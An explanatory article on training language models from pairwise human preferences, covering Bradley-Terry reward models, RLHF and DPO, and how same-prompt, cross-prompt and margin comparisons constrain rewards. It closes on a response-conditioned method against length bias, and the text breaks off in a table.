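# Intra-sample and inter-sample preference signals in learning from pairwise human feedback

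## Pairwise feedback and the kinds of comparison it contains

Learning from pairwise human feedback is a family of methods for training language models on people's choices between answers. A person reads a prompt and two answers to it and marks the better one. Training then makes the model more likely to produce the kind of answers people preferred. Developers apply these methods to models that have already learnt to predict text, because the aim of predicting the next word of a web page differs from that of following a user's instructions, as Ouyang, Wu and colleagues argued in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022).

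Nearly all training on pairwise feedback uses comparisons between two answers to the same prompt. One can also compare the quality of answers to different prompts, how well a single answer suits two different prompts, or how strong two preferences are. A smaller body of research, most of it from 2024 onwards, tries to use these comparisons as well, but they have no standard names.

### How a preference record comes about

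Suppose one user asks a chatbot to "suggest a dinner for tonight" ($x_1$), and another asks it to "suggest a vegetarian dinner for tonight" ($x_2$). For both prompts, the model produces the same two answers, a recipe for lentil curry ($y_1$) and a recipe for roast chicken ($y_2$). Real models would rarely do this, but assuming it lets us use the same example throughout. Given the first prompt, an annotator slightly prefers the lentil curry, perhaps because its steps are clearer. Given the second, the annotator strongly prefers the lentil curry because roast chicken isn't vegetarian.

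Each judgment becomes a record, which many authors call a sample, consisting of the prompt $x$, the preferred answer $y_w$ ("w" for winner) and the rejected answer $y_l$ ("l" for loser). The two records in the example are $(x_1, y_1, y_2)$ and $(x_2, y_1, y_2)$, which differ only in the prompt. The data do not show that the annotator hesitated over the first judgment but not the second.

To train the InstructGPT models, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine answers to a prompt at a time. A ranking of $K$ answers yields $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so each ranking gave between 6 and 36 comparisons, all between answers to the same prompt. Pairs from one ranking overlap heavily. When the researchers shuffled the pairs into one dataset, the model they trained on it overfitted after a single pass, so they switched to processing all the pairs from one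 prompt together. The labelers agreed with each other about 73% of the time.

According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), pairwise choices remain common because they are simple to collect and fit naturally into statistical models of choice. The same book warns against treating them as ground truth, because two reasonable annotators may disagree and a labeler may reward a confident answer that is wrong. "Human" feedback also does not always come from human annotators. *A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes datasets labeled by a language model prompted with written principles, and others labeled by a rule of thumb, such as preferring the answer with more upvotes on a question-and-answer site. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) gives the usual source of labels as human annotators, a carefully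 prompted language model, or both.

### The Bradley-Terry model and its loss

Training needs a bridge from choices to numbers. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and which statisticians have long used to rank sports teams from the results of their matches. It assumes that every answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a reward $r(x,y)$, a single number for how good the answer is, and that the probability of a choice depends on the difference between two rewards:

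$$\Pr(\text{the annotator chooses } y_1) = \sigma(d), \qquad \text{where } d = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)$$

The symbol $\sigma$ stands for the logistic function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, which turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%. For the dinner example, take these invented rewards:

| | Lentil curry ($y_1$) | Roast chicken ($y_2$) |
|---|---|---|
| Any dinner ($x_1$) | 2 | 1 |
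| Vegetarian dinner ($x_2$) | 2.5 | −1 |

For the first prompt, the difference is 1, and the model's predicted probability that an annotator chooses the lentil curry is about 73%. For the second, the difference is 3.5, and the corresponding probability is about 97%. The margin of a record is the reward of the preferred answer minus the reward of the rejected one.

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) gives one set of conditions under which this formula holds: each answer has a fixed true value, each annotator perceives that value with a personal bias, and the differences between those biases follow a logistic distribution. The 73% is then the probability that an annotator drawn at random prefers the lentil curry. Real data can violate the model's assumptions. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026)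 ties the model's validity to a conditional-independence condition on preferred and rejected answers, and suggests that this condition may fail when someone has made the preferred answer by editing the rejected one.

Sports leagues and language models also differ greatly in how much data each competitor gets. Sun, Shen and Ton cite a public arena in which 130 chatbots met in more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 each. A prompt-answer pair in a preference dataset typically appears in only one comparison. That is too little data to estimate a separate reward for each pair, so in practice a neural network, the reward model, computes the reward from the text and generalizes to texts that no annotator has seen.

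To fit the reward model, one minimises the negative logarithm of the probability it assigns to the choices annotators made:

$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

The $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over all records. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that this is logistic regression on reward differences. It trains the network to put one answer above another for the same prompt without fixing how good either is in absolute terms. With the invented rewards, the first dinner record contributes a loss of about 0.31 and the second about 0.03. The first therefore has a stronger effect on the network, because the gap between the model's current rewards is narrower. How strongly the annotator felt is not an input to the loss, though some of that information can enter indirectly through frequencies if many annotators judge similar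 pairs and split more on some than on others.

### From records to a trained model

The older route from preference records to a better language model is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it has separate stages. Ouyang and colleagues first fine-tuned GPT-3 on answers that labelers had written themselves. They then trained a reward model on the rankings. It was a copy of the fine-tuned language model with its final layer replaced, so that it put out one number in place of a next word. In the last stage the language model wrote answers to fresh prompts, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) shifted the language model towards higher scores. The quantity to maximise at this stage is

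$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the language model in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of it from before this stage. The KL divergence measures how much the two models differ in the answers they give, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that difference is penalized. Without the penalty, the model can learn to produce odd texts on which the reward model's scores are no longer reliable. Labelers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model trained with this method to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

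Reward models are also useful without reinforcement learning. In best-of-N sampling, the language model generates $N$ answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the one with the highest score. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, point out that this requires comparing only the candidates for one prompt, and that adding the same constant to all their scores would not change the winner. Developers also use reward models to filter training data, for example by keeping the best-scored 30% of a large pool of answers. This requires comparing answers to different prompts, which the standard loss does not train the reward model to do.

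Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) drops the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that one can train the language model on the records directly, with the loss

$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

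The expression $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$. Each fraction is the factor by which training has changed that probability relative to the frozen copy, and $\beta$ times its logarithm replaces the reward. Suppose training has doubled the probability of the lentil curry after the first prompt and halved that of the chicken. With $\beta = 0.1$, the difference in brackets is about 0.14, and the implied chance that an annotator prefers the curry is only 53%, so training continues to raise the curry's probability relative to the chicken's. This effect is strongest on records where the model still has the two answers in the wrong order.

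DPO uses preference data in the same way as RLHF, although it does not sample during training or fit a second network. Both losses contain a difference between two answers to the same prompt, which is why a term that depends only on the prompt cancels in DPO.

### Four comparisons from two prompts and two answers

The table of dinner rewards has four entries, and there is more than one way to subtract them.

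A same-prompt comparison compares two responses in the same row. The difference is $r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)$, which is $2 - 1 = 1$ for the first prompt. The annotator decides which of two dinners better answers the request.

A cross-prompt comparison sets one prompt-answer pair against another with a different prompt, so the reward difference is $r(x_1,y_1) - r(x_2,y_2)$. With the rewards above, that is $2 - (-1) = 3$. The annotator judges whether the user who wanted any dinner and got lentil curry was better served than the user who wanted a vegetarian dinner and got chicken. People make such judgments all the time. *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges* (Bansal, Suvarna and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a shopper who finds an accurate, detailed review of a camera better than a vague review of a film. The Bradley-Terry formula also allows these comparisons because it takes any two rewards,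 and Sun, Shen and Ton note that their version does not require the two sides to share a prompt.

A response-conditioned comparison is a cross-prompt comparison that keeps the response fixed and takes the difference $r(x_1,y) - r(x_2,y)$. For the chicken recipe, this difference is $1 - (-1) = 2$. The annotator, or a program that can check the request, decides which prompt the response answers better. Both rewards are in the same column of the table.

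The margin comparison uses all four entries. It is a difference of two differences,

$$\big[r(x_2,y_1) - r(x_2,y_2)\big] - \big[r(x_1,y_1) - r(x_1,y_2)\big]$$

and comes to $3.5 - 1 = 2.5$. It expresses what the two records failed to preserve, that the preference for lentil curry was stronger when the user had asked for vegetarian food. The two records need not share their answers. One can equally compare the margin of a dinner record with the margin of a record about tax forms.

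Margin comparisons and cross-prompt comparisons can favor opposite pairs of answers, though they are easy to confuse because both span prompts. Two excellent answers to one prompt may differ very little in quality, while two poor answers to another differ a lot. The second pair then has the larger margin, even though either answer in the first pair would be preferred to either answer in the second.

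### What different authors call them

*Multi-Level Aware Preference Learning* (Sun, Cai and colleagues, 2025) uses the terms "intra-sample" and "inter-sample" in describing a method for training models to obey several instructions in one prompt. Its intra-sample data are response-conditioned comparisons, each consisting of one answer and two prompts, $(x_w, x_l, y)$, where the answer fits the first prompt better. Each inter-sample comparison uses one pair of answers under two prompts and compares the log odds of the preference in each case. This is a margin comparison, because the log odds of a preference equal the margin under the Bradley-Terry model. The paper's abstract uses "intra-sample" differently, criticising earlier methods that compare two answers to one prompt for staying at the "intra-sample level".

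The confusion comes from the word "sample". In an ordinary dataset each record has one prompt, so comparing the chicken recipe under two prompts requires two records. Sun, Cai and colleagues build new records that contain both prompts, so the same comparison falls inside one record. A reader who takes "inter-sample" to mean "between answers to different prompts" will therefore look for this comparison in the wrong half of their method.

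Other authors name the comparison by whether the prompt stays the same, which is clearer. Sun, Shen and Ton call the two kinds same-prompt and cross-prompt comparisons, and *Reviving The Classics* (2025), a paper on choosing which pairs to send to annotators, calls the former "in-prompt". Bansal and colleagues call a judgment between responses to one instruction "conditional" and a judgment between two whole instruction-response pairs "joint". Their joint preferences include the conditional ones as the special case where the two instructions are the same. *Relative Preference Optimization* (2024) distinguishes identical from diverse prompts. *ResponseRank* (2025) calls the size of a single reward difference "preference strength".

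| Comparison | In symbols | Names in the literature |
|---|---|---|
| Same-prompt | $r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)$ | "in-prompt" in *Reviving The Classics*; "within-prompt" in Modrzejewski and Radzikowski; "conditional" in Bansal and colleagues; "intra-sample" in the abstract of Sun, Cai and colleagues |
| Cross-prompt | $r(x_1,y_1) - r(x_2,y_2)$ | "joint" in Bansal and colleagues; contrast across "diverse prompts" in *Relative Preference Optimization* |
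| Response-conditioned | $r(x_1,y) - r(x_2,y)$ | "intra-sample" in the method of Sun, Cai and colleagues |
| Margin comparison | difference of two same-prompt differences | "inter-sample" in Sun, Cai and colleagues; a comparison of "preference strength" in the terms of *ResponseRank* |

The standard loss in both reward modelling and DPO uses only the comparison in the first row. What does each of the other three add?

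## What each kind of comparison can reveal about a reward

Suppose someone takes a finished reward model and adds 3 to its score for every answer to one particular prompt. The model still puts the answers to that prompt in the same order, with the same gaps between them, so its predictions for ordinary preference records don't change. An amount like this, which depends on the prompt alone, is a prompt offset. If $c(x)$ is the offset for prompt $x$, the altered reward is

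$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + c(x)$$

Substituting $r'$ into the four comparisons shows which of them could detect the change. In a same-prompt comparison both answers carry the same $c(x)$, and subtraction removes it. A margin comparison is a difference between two same-prompt differences, so the offsets cancel there too. A cross-prompt comparison keeps them:

$$r'(x_1,y_1) - r'(x_2,y_2) = r(x_1,y_1) - r(x_2,y_2) + c(x_1) - c(x_2)$$

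In a response-conditioned comparison, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the same text, and there is the same extra term, $c(x_1) - c(x_2)$.

Rafailov and colleagues call two rewards equivalent when they differ only by a function of the prompt, and point out that equivalent rewards give identical preference probabilities under the Bradley-Terry model. The shift between two equivalent rewards can therefore be different for every prompt. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) correctly describes the property as invariance to additive shifts in the reward scale, but this description understates how much of the reward the preference probabilities leave undetermined.

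### Two rewards that fit the same records

Suppose two prompts, A and B, have two answers each. The answers to A have rewards 2.0 and 1.0, and the answers to B have rewards 5.0 and 4.5. Lowering both of B's rewards by 4 makes them 1.0 and 0.5.

| | Original rewards | After lowering B by 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to A | 2.0 and 1.0 | 2.0 and 1.0 |
| Answers to B | 5.0 and 4.5 | 1.0 and 0.5 |
| Probability that A's better answer beats A's worse one | 0.731 | 0.731 |
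| Probability that B's better answer beats B's worse one | 0.622 | 0.622 |
| A's margin minus B's margin | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Probability that A's better answer beats B's worse one | 0.076 | 0.818 |

The standard loss on the two records is 0.313 for A and 0.474 for B under either set of rewards. The loss therefore gives no basis for choosing between the sets, even with a million more same-prompt judgments. But the sets differ on almost everything that involves both prompts. Under the original rewards, even the worse answer to B scores far higher than either answer to A, whereas after the shift, the highest-scoring of the four answers is one of A's.

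In the dinner example from earlier, this can reverse a response-conditioned comparison. Roast chicken had a reward of 1 for the user who wanted any dinner and −1 for the user who wanted a vegetarian one, so the model's probability that chicken suits the first request better is $\sigma(2)$, or 0.88. Adding 3 to the rewards of both answers to the vegetarian request raises chicken's reward there to 2 and lowers that probability to $\sigma(-1)$, or 0.27. The model now rates roast chicken as a better answer to the vegetarian request than to the request for any dinner. Lentil curry's reward for the vegetarian request is still 3.5 higher than chicken's, so no same-prompt test would expose the error.

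### How much of the reward each comparison fixes

Under the Bradley-Terry model, as Sun, Shen and Ton recall, enough matches between sports teams let one estimate every team's ability up to a single additive constant. This works when matches connect all the teams, directly or through common opponents. Same-prompt data resemble a set of leagues whose teams never play outside their own league. The results rank the teams in each league, but they cannot show whether the champions of one would beat the bottom team of another, because each league has its own free constant.

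One can count what is missing. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 prompts with two answers each, so there are 20,000 rewards. If we treat each of them as a separate unknown, they split up as follows:

- 10,000 margins, one per prompt, which same-prompt comparisons can fix;
- 9,999 differences between the offsets of different prompts, which only cross-prompt comparisons (including response-conditioned ones) can fix;
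- one constant for the whole table, which no comparison can fix, since adding 1 to every reward changes no difference at all.

Same-prompt data therefore cannot determine half of the table. With $K$ answers per prompt, the undetermined share falls to $1/K$, because each prompt has $K-1$ differences between its answers but only one offset. Margin comparisons are not in the list because they add no unknowns.

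Once the margins are known, comparing any answer to A with any answer to B is enough to determine the offset between the two prompts. Determining all the offsets in the table takes 9,999 such cross-prompt comparisons, arranged so that every prompt is connected to every other, directly or through other prompts. Each comparison requires the probability that one answer is preferred to the other, though, and a single annotator's choice is only a noisy indication of it.

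The offset reflects whatever makes annotators favor one prompt-answer pair over another beyond the margins, and some of this may have nothing to do with the quality of the answer. For example, an annotator might mark a pair down because of what the user asked for. Bansal and colleagues expect such a bias when one instruction calls for a helpful answer and the other for a harmful one, and suggest choosing pairs of similar instructions.

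### The case for same-prompt data alone

None of this matters if nobody needs the offset, and there is a good argument that training a language model doesn't. Recall that the reinforcement-learning stage maximises expected reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the frozen reference model. For one prompt, and for any language model $\pi$, this quantity can be rewritten as

$$\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,r(x,y) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*\big)$$

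where

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

The term $\beta \log Z(x)$ does not depend on $\pi$, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two models are the same. So the best possible model is $\pi^*$. Its probability for each answer is the reference model's probability multiplied by a factor that grows with the reward, then divided by $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities sum to one.

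Adding $c(x)$ to the reward multiplies the numerator by $\exp(c(x)/\beta)$. It multiplies every term of $Z(x)$ by the same factor, and the two cancel. Suppose the two answers to prompt B are the only ones possible, the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5, and $\beta = 1$. The best model then gives them probabilities of 0.622 and 0.378, both before and after the shift by 4. (The figure 0.622 matches the preference probability in the table only because $\beta$ is 1 and the reference model is indifferent.)

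Rafailov and colleagues state the invariance as a lemma and conclude that any reward in a family of equivalent rewards will do for their purpose. This holds even though one network has to serve all prompts. Since the training prompts don't depend on the model, an offset adds the same constant to the objective for every setting of the network's parameters, including those far from optimal.

Reinforcement learning practitioners deliberately remove the offset. A basic policy-gradient method samples an answer and raises its probability in proportion to its reward. With rewards of 5.0 and 4.5, the method strongly raises the probability of both answers to B, and the small difference between them becomes clear only after averaging over many samples. Rafailov and colleagues note that leaving the term $\beta \log Z(x)$ in the reward does not change the optimum but can make the gradient so variable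 that learning becomes unstable. To avoid this, earlier projects subtracted a baseline, such as the reward of a human-written answer to the same prompt.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a later reinforcement-learning algorithm, does this subtraction itself. It samples a group of answers to one prompt and subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward. Sun, Cai and colleagues mention that using relative rewards inside a group removes the need to estimate a value function, which forecasts the expected reward. For prompt B, the mean is 4.75, and the two answers end up at +0.25 and −0.25. After the shift, the mean is 0.75, but the results are the same. GRPO therefore discards B's offset in its first step, even if a developer has paid annotators to determine it.

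Best-of-N sampling needs only the order of one prompt's answers, which is less information than the margins between them. Sun, Shen and Ton use this to argue that a reward model can differ from the true reward by any order-preserving transformation and still pick out the best answer.

### Where the argument runs out

The argument above assumes that the reward model already has the right margins and leaves out how many comparisons it takes to learn them. According to results that Sun, Shen and Ton cite, estimating $N$ separate scores from random pairings takes at least on the order of $N \log N$ comparisons, and the best known methods need more. For the 20,000 answers above, that is around 200,000 comparisons, ignoring constant factors, while a typical preference dataset would have 10,000.

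Reward models can be fitted to so little data because they compute every score from the text, with parameters that all prompts share. The simplest version, which Sun, Shen and Ton trace back to 1973, makes the reward a weighted sum of features of the text. Fitting it is a logistic regression on the difference between the features of the two sides of each comparison. If one feature is the number of factual errors in the answer, every comparison in which the two answers have different numbers of errors helps to estimate how much an error lowers the reward.

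Unlike in the league analogy, same-prompt data can teach a model something about comparisons across prompts. Once the model has learnt how much an error lowers the reward, it can predict that an answer to prompt A with one error beats an answer to prompt B with four. But this prediction assumes that the prompts themselves don't affect the comparison, which same-prompt data can't test. A feature such as the prompt's difficulty is the same for both answers in a record, so its difference is always zero and the data can't determine its weight.

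Neural networks blur the line between the two kinds of feature, but the principle carries over. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* gives the gradient of the loss for one record as

$$-\big(1-\sigma(\Delta r)\big)\,\big(\nabla r(x,y_w) - \nabla r(x,y_l)\big)$$

where $\Delta r$ is the margin the model currently predicts. Any part of the network that raises the scores of both answers equally contributes nothing to the second bracket. Such a part receives no correction from same-prompt data. The offset doesn't stay at zero, however. It drifts as training changes parameters for other reasons, and the finished reward model has some offset for every prompt that nobody ever checked.

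Second, cross-prompt comparisons can help with the margins themselves. If both answers to prompt A have one error, comparing them gives no information about how much errors lower the reward. Comparing one of them with an answer to prompt B that has four errors does give some, and because the model shares weights across prompts, this improves its margins on every prompt where answers differ in accuracy. However, the comparison also depends on the prompts' own effects, which are additional unknowns. Whether the benefit outweighs this drawback depends on the data and on how accurately people label such pairs.

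Sun, Shen and Ton prove that, under certain assumptions about the smoothness of the true reward, a neural network's predicted preference probabilities approach the true ones as the number of comparisons grows. This holds whether or not the two responses in a comparison share a prompt. The result bounds the average error over pairs drawn in the same way as the training pairs, so if a network is trained only on same-prompt pairs, the guarantee covers only same-prompt predictions.

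Finally, some people do need the offset, because they use reward models for more than training a policy. For example, a developer might keep every answer to prompts A and B that scores above 1.5 as training data. With the original rewards, the filter keeps A's better answer and both answers to B. After the shift, it keeps only A's better answer. A service might also use rewards to decide which prompt gets extra attempts, since best-of-N requires so much computation that Rafailov and colleagues consider it impractical even for moderate $N$. If the service chooses the prompt whose best draft so far scores lowest, the original rewards send the extra attempts to A, where the best draft scores 2.0 against B's 5.0. The shifted rewards send them to B, where the best draft scores only 1.0. Both sets of rewards fit the same-prompt data equally well, so a developer with no other data has no grounds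 for choosing between them.

### When margin comparisons add something new

Margin comparisons don't detect the offset, and under an exact Bradley-Terry model, enough ordinary data would make them redundant. If unlimited annotators judge the same pair of answers to prompt A, and a share $p$ of them choose the better one, the margin is the log odds of that choice, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. A share of 0.731 means a margin of 1.0, and a share of 0.622 on prompt B means a margin of 0.5. This shows that A's margin is larger by 0.5 without asking anyone to compare two preferences. Sun, Cai and colleagues apply the Bradley-Terry formula to two such margins, so the probability that one record shows the stronger preference is the logistic function of the difference between its margin and the other's. For A and B that is $\sigma(0.5)$. The formula uses only the margins, which unlimited same-prompt judgments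 would reveal.

Margin comparisons can therefore add information only when the number of judgments per pair is limited, and in real datasets most pairs have just one. Telling a margin of 1.0 from a margin of 0.5 by counting choices would take roughly 150 judgments of each pair before the gap between the two shares was twice its standard error. Strong preferences are even harder to tell apart because their shares are all close to 100%. Margins of 4 and 5 correspond to shares of 98.2% and 99.3%, and separating those takes about 760 judgments of each pair. A single reliable statement that one preference is stronger than another could therefore replace hundreds of ordinary labels.

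The statement has to be cheap as well as trustworthy, or the developer might as well buy ordinary labels. Two sources may be cheap enough. *ResponseRank* treats the time annotators take to choose as a sign of how far apart the two options are, and annotation software can record that time at almost no cost. Sun, Cai and colleagues use a program to add instructions to a prompt, such as a minimum word count. If the preferred answer meets the new instructions and the rejected one breaks at least one of them, the preference should become stronger, and no annotator has to confirm it.

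The redundancy also depends on the model being exact. Sun, Shen and Ton discuss an alternative in which annotators' biases differ by normally distributed amounts. A share of 73.1% then corresponds to a margin of about 0.62 instead of 1.0, and a share of 97.1% to about 1.9 instead of 3.5. Both models put the two margins in the same order but give different ratios between them. If annotators are also more erratic on some prompts than on others, even the order can be wrong, because the share of choices depends on the margin relative to the noise. A developer could then learn something from independent evidence about preference strength that no number of same-prompt choices would provide.

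### The normalising term in DPO

DPO has no separate reward model, so one might expect the prompt offset to disappear from the problem. It comes back as soon as one tries to train on cross-prompt comparisons. The reason lies in the formula for $\pi^*$ above. Taking logarithms and rearranging it gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

This step, which *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) also presents as the key idea of the method, expresses the reward in terms of the language model's probabilities. The normalising term $\beta \log Z(x)$ is hard to compute exactly because it requires summing over every possible answer. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ texts of 100 tokens alone.

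In a same-prompt comparison the term appears twice with opposite signs and cancels, which leaves the DPO loss. It cancels in margin comparisons for the same reason. In a cross-prompt comparison it does not:

$$r(x_1,y_1) - r(x_2,y_2) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_1\mid x_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1\mid x_1)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_2\mid x_2)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2\mid x_2)} + \beta\big(\log Z(x_1) - \log Z(x_2)\big)$$

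The leftover can be large. Under the same assumptions as before (two possible answers per prompt, equally likely at first, and $\beta = 1$), the original rewards split up like this:

| | Reward | Log-probability ratio | Normalising term |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, better answer | 2.0 | 0.380 | 1.620 |
| A, worse answer | 1.0 | −0.620 | 1.620 |
| B, better answer | 5.0 | 0.219 | 4.781 |
| B, worse answer | 4.5 | −0.281 | 4.781 |

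Lowering B's rewards by 4 would lower its normalising term by 4, to 0.781, and leave the log-probability ratios unchanged. Rafailov and colleagues treat these ratios as a valid reward and prove that each family of equivalent rewards contains exactly one member of this form. DPO therefore chooses an offset for every prompt, the one that makes $\log Z(x)$ zero. This convention makes the algebra work and doesn't depend on annotators' opinions about different prompts. Under it, the better answer to A scores higher than the better answer to B, although its original reward is 3 lower.

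#### Dropping the term

One way to train on cross-prompt pairs is to ignore the leftover and compare the ratios directly. According to Bansal and colleagues, *Relative Preference Optimization* does this, contrasting the conditional likelihood of a winning answer with that of a losing answer to another prompt. This amounts to assuming that $Z$ is the same for both prompts. Since $\beta \log Z(x)$ is the highest value of the training objective that any model can reach on prompt $x$, it means assuming that this maximum is the same for both. That may be close to true for two phrasings of one question, but it is far from true for A and B.

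In the example, the difference between the ratios for A's better answer and B's worse one is 0.661, which implies that annotators would choose A's answer 66% of the time. The correct figure is 7.6%. If about 92% of annotators favor B's worse answer, as the original rewards predict, training without the term will raise the probability of that answer and lower that of A's better answer until the ratios fit the labels more closely. Both changes make the model worse, because a user who sends prompt A gains nothing from B having good answers. Same-prompt records in the dataset would partly counteract these changes. With the correct normalising terms in the loss, the best model would already predict 7.6%, so the labels would not change it on average.

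#### Using joint probabilities

Bansal and colleagues avoid the leftover by replacing the probability of the answer given the prompt with the probability of the prompt and answer together. Their method, Joint Preference Optimization (JPO), otherwise has the same loss as DPO. Because a joint probability is the product of the prompt's probability and the answer's conditional probability, the new ratio has two parts:

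$$\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(x,y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x,y)} = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)}$$

The first part is the same as in DPO. The second, which Bansal and colleagues describe as a correction factor, is the change in how likely the model is to produce the prompt itself. When the two responses being compared have the same prompt, the correction cancels and JPO reduces to DPO.

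To see what the correction assumes, imagine that the language model writes prompts as well as answers, and that the KL penalty applies to the whole text. The derivation from before goes through with $(x,y)$ in place of $y$, and the best model is

$$\pi^*(x,y) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x,y)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)}{Z}$$

All prompts now share a single $Z$, so it cancels in every comparison. Summing over answers gives the probability of each prompt, $\pi^*(x) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)\,Z(x)/Z$, which makes the correction in a cross-prompt comparison equal to the missing term, $\beta(\log Z(x_1) - \log Z(x_2))$. The model's conditional probabilities $\pi^*(y\mid x)$ are the same as in ordinary training, so in theory the method learns from cross-prompt labels without distorting the answers.

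The model absorbs the offset by changing the probability of the prompt. If A and B were the only prompts and started at 50% each, the best model would generate B about 96% of the time under the original rewards, and about 30% of the time after B's rewards fall by 4. The joint loss therefore trains the model to assign higher probability to prompts that have good answers. This isn't useful in a deployed chatbot, because users write the prompts. It is harmless if the network can change the probabilities of prompts without changing how it answers them. The algebra assumes this is possible, but it may not be in a network with shared parameters.

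The correction's accuracy also depends on training. The correction cancels in same-prompt records, so only cross-prompt comparisons, or generalization from them, move the probability of a prompt towards the right value. The log-probability of a prompt is a sum over its tokens, so small changes per token add up in long prompts. A change of 0.01 per token over a 400-token Reddit post moves the log-probability by 4, which at $\beta = 0.1$ shifts the comparison by 0.4, nearly as much as the margin on prompt B.

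Sun, Cai and colleagues use both forms in one method. For margin comparisons, their DPO loss uses ordinary conditional probabilities, which are sufficient because the normalising terms cancel. For response-conditioned comparisons, it uses joint probabilities, each of which can be factored into the probability of the answer and the probability of the prompt given the answer. Because both prompts share the same answer, the first factor cancels, and the loss compares how likely each prompt is given that answer.

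## One answer judged under two prompts

A reward model can fit many ordinary preference records without using the prompt. If annotators usually choose the longer answer, a model that only counts words will predict most of their choices. Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2025) measured the extent of this effect and proposed response-conditioned comparisons as a remedy in *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling*.

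### How little the prompt can matter

Cai and colleagues trained reward models on human rankings from OpenAssistant, a public collection of chatbot conversations. They tested each model on held-out records with the right prompt, with the words "empty prompt" in its place, and with a prompt from another record. The reward model based on Qwen2-1.5B-Base was 63.9% accurate with the right prompt, 64.1% with "empty prompt" and 64.4% with another record's prompt. Across six models, changing the prompt left the choice between the two answers the same at least 85% of the time. The right prompt hardly helped, though one would expect it to. One would also expect a model to do better than chance without it, because some answers are worse whatever the question.

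Length accounts for much of this. The preferred answer was longer in 59.8% of the test records, so always choosing the longer answer would be nearly as accurate as the trained models. The Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct reward model picked the preferred answer 95.5% of the time when it was at least 100 words longer than the rejected one, and 9.1% of the time when it was at least 100 words shorter.

To measure quality separately from length, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite the test answers so that each pair appeared twice, once with the rejected answer longer and once with it shorter. Choosing answers by word count scores exactly 50% on this test. Twenty volunteers, who each judged ten pairs, agreed with 90.5% of the labels. The ordinary reward models scored between 54% and 61%.

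One response to length bias is to remove length from the reward. In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee (2026) do this by changing the answers to create training pairs with similar content but different lengths, and pairs with different content but similar lengths. But users sometimes care about length. *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* argues that the preferred length depends on the query and that earlier corrections lost accuracy by ignoring this. *One Bias After Another* (2026) aims more narrowly to stop length from changing the reward when two answers are equally correct. Cai and colleagues want the reward model to consider length when the prompt specifies it, and otherwise to judge content.

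### Making an answer meet or break a length limit

An earlier method called LIFT teaches length limits by adding one to the prompt and still comparing two answers. It reverses the label when only the rejected answer meets the limit. Cai and colleagues extended LIFT to minimum lengths and found that reward models trained this way quickly learnt the limits but mostly did no better than ordinary ones on quality. In the records that taught length, checking the limit was enough to predict the label, so those records did little to train the model to use the content.

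Their own method, the response-conditioned Bradley-Terry model (Rc-BT), keeps the answer and changes the prompt. Suppose that in the first dinner record, the lentil curry recipe is 120 words long and the roast chicken recipe 80. A program can put "Answer the following instruction using 100 words or less" before the request for a dinner, which gives a prompt that the curry recipe breaks. With a limit of 90 words, it gives a prompt that the chicken recipe meets. This makes two new records:

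| Answer on both sides | Preferred prompt | Rejected prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Lentil curry, 120 words | no limit | limit of 100 words |
| Roast chicken, 80 words | limit of 90 words | no limit |

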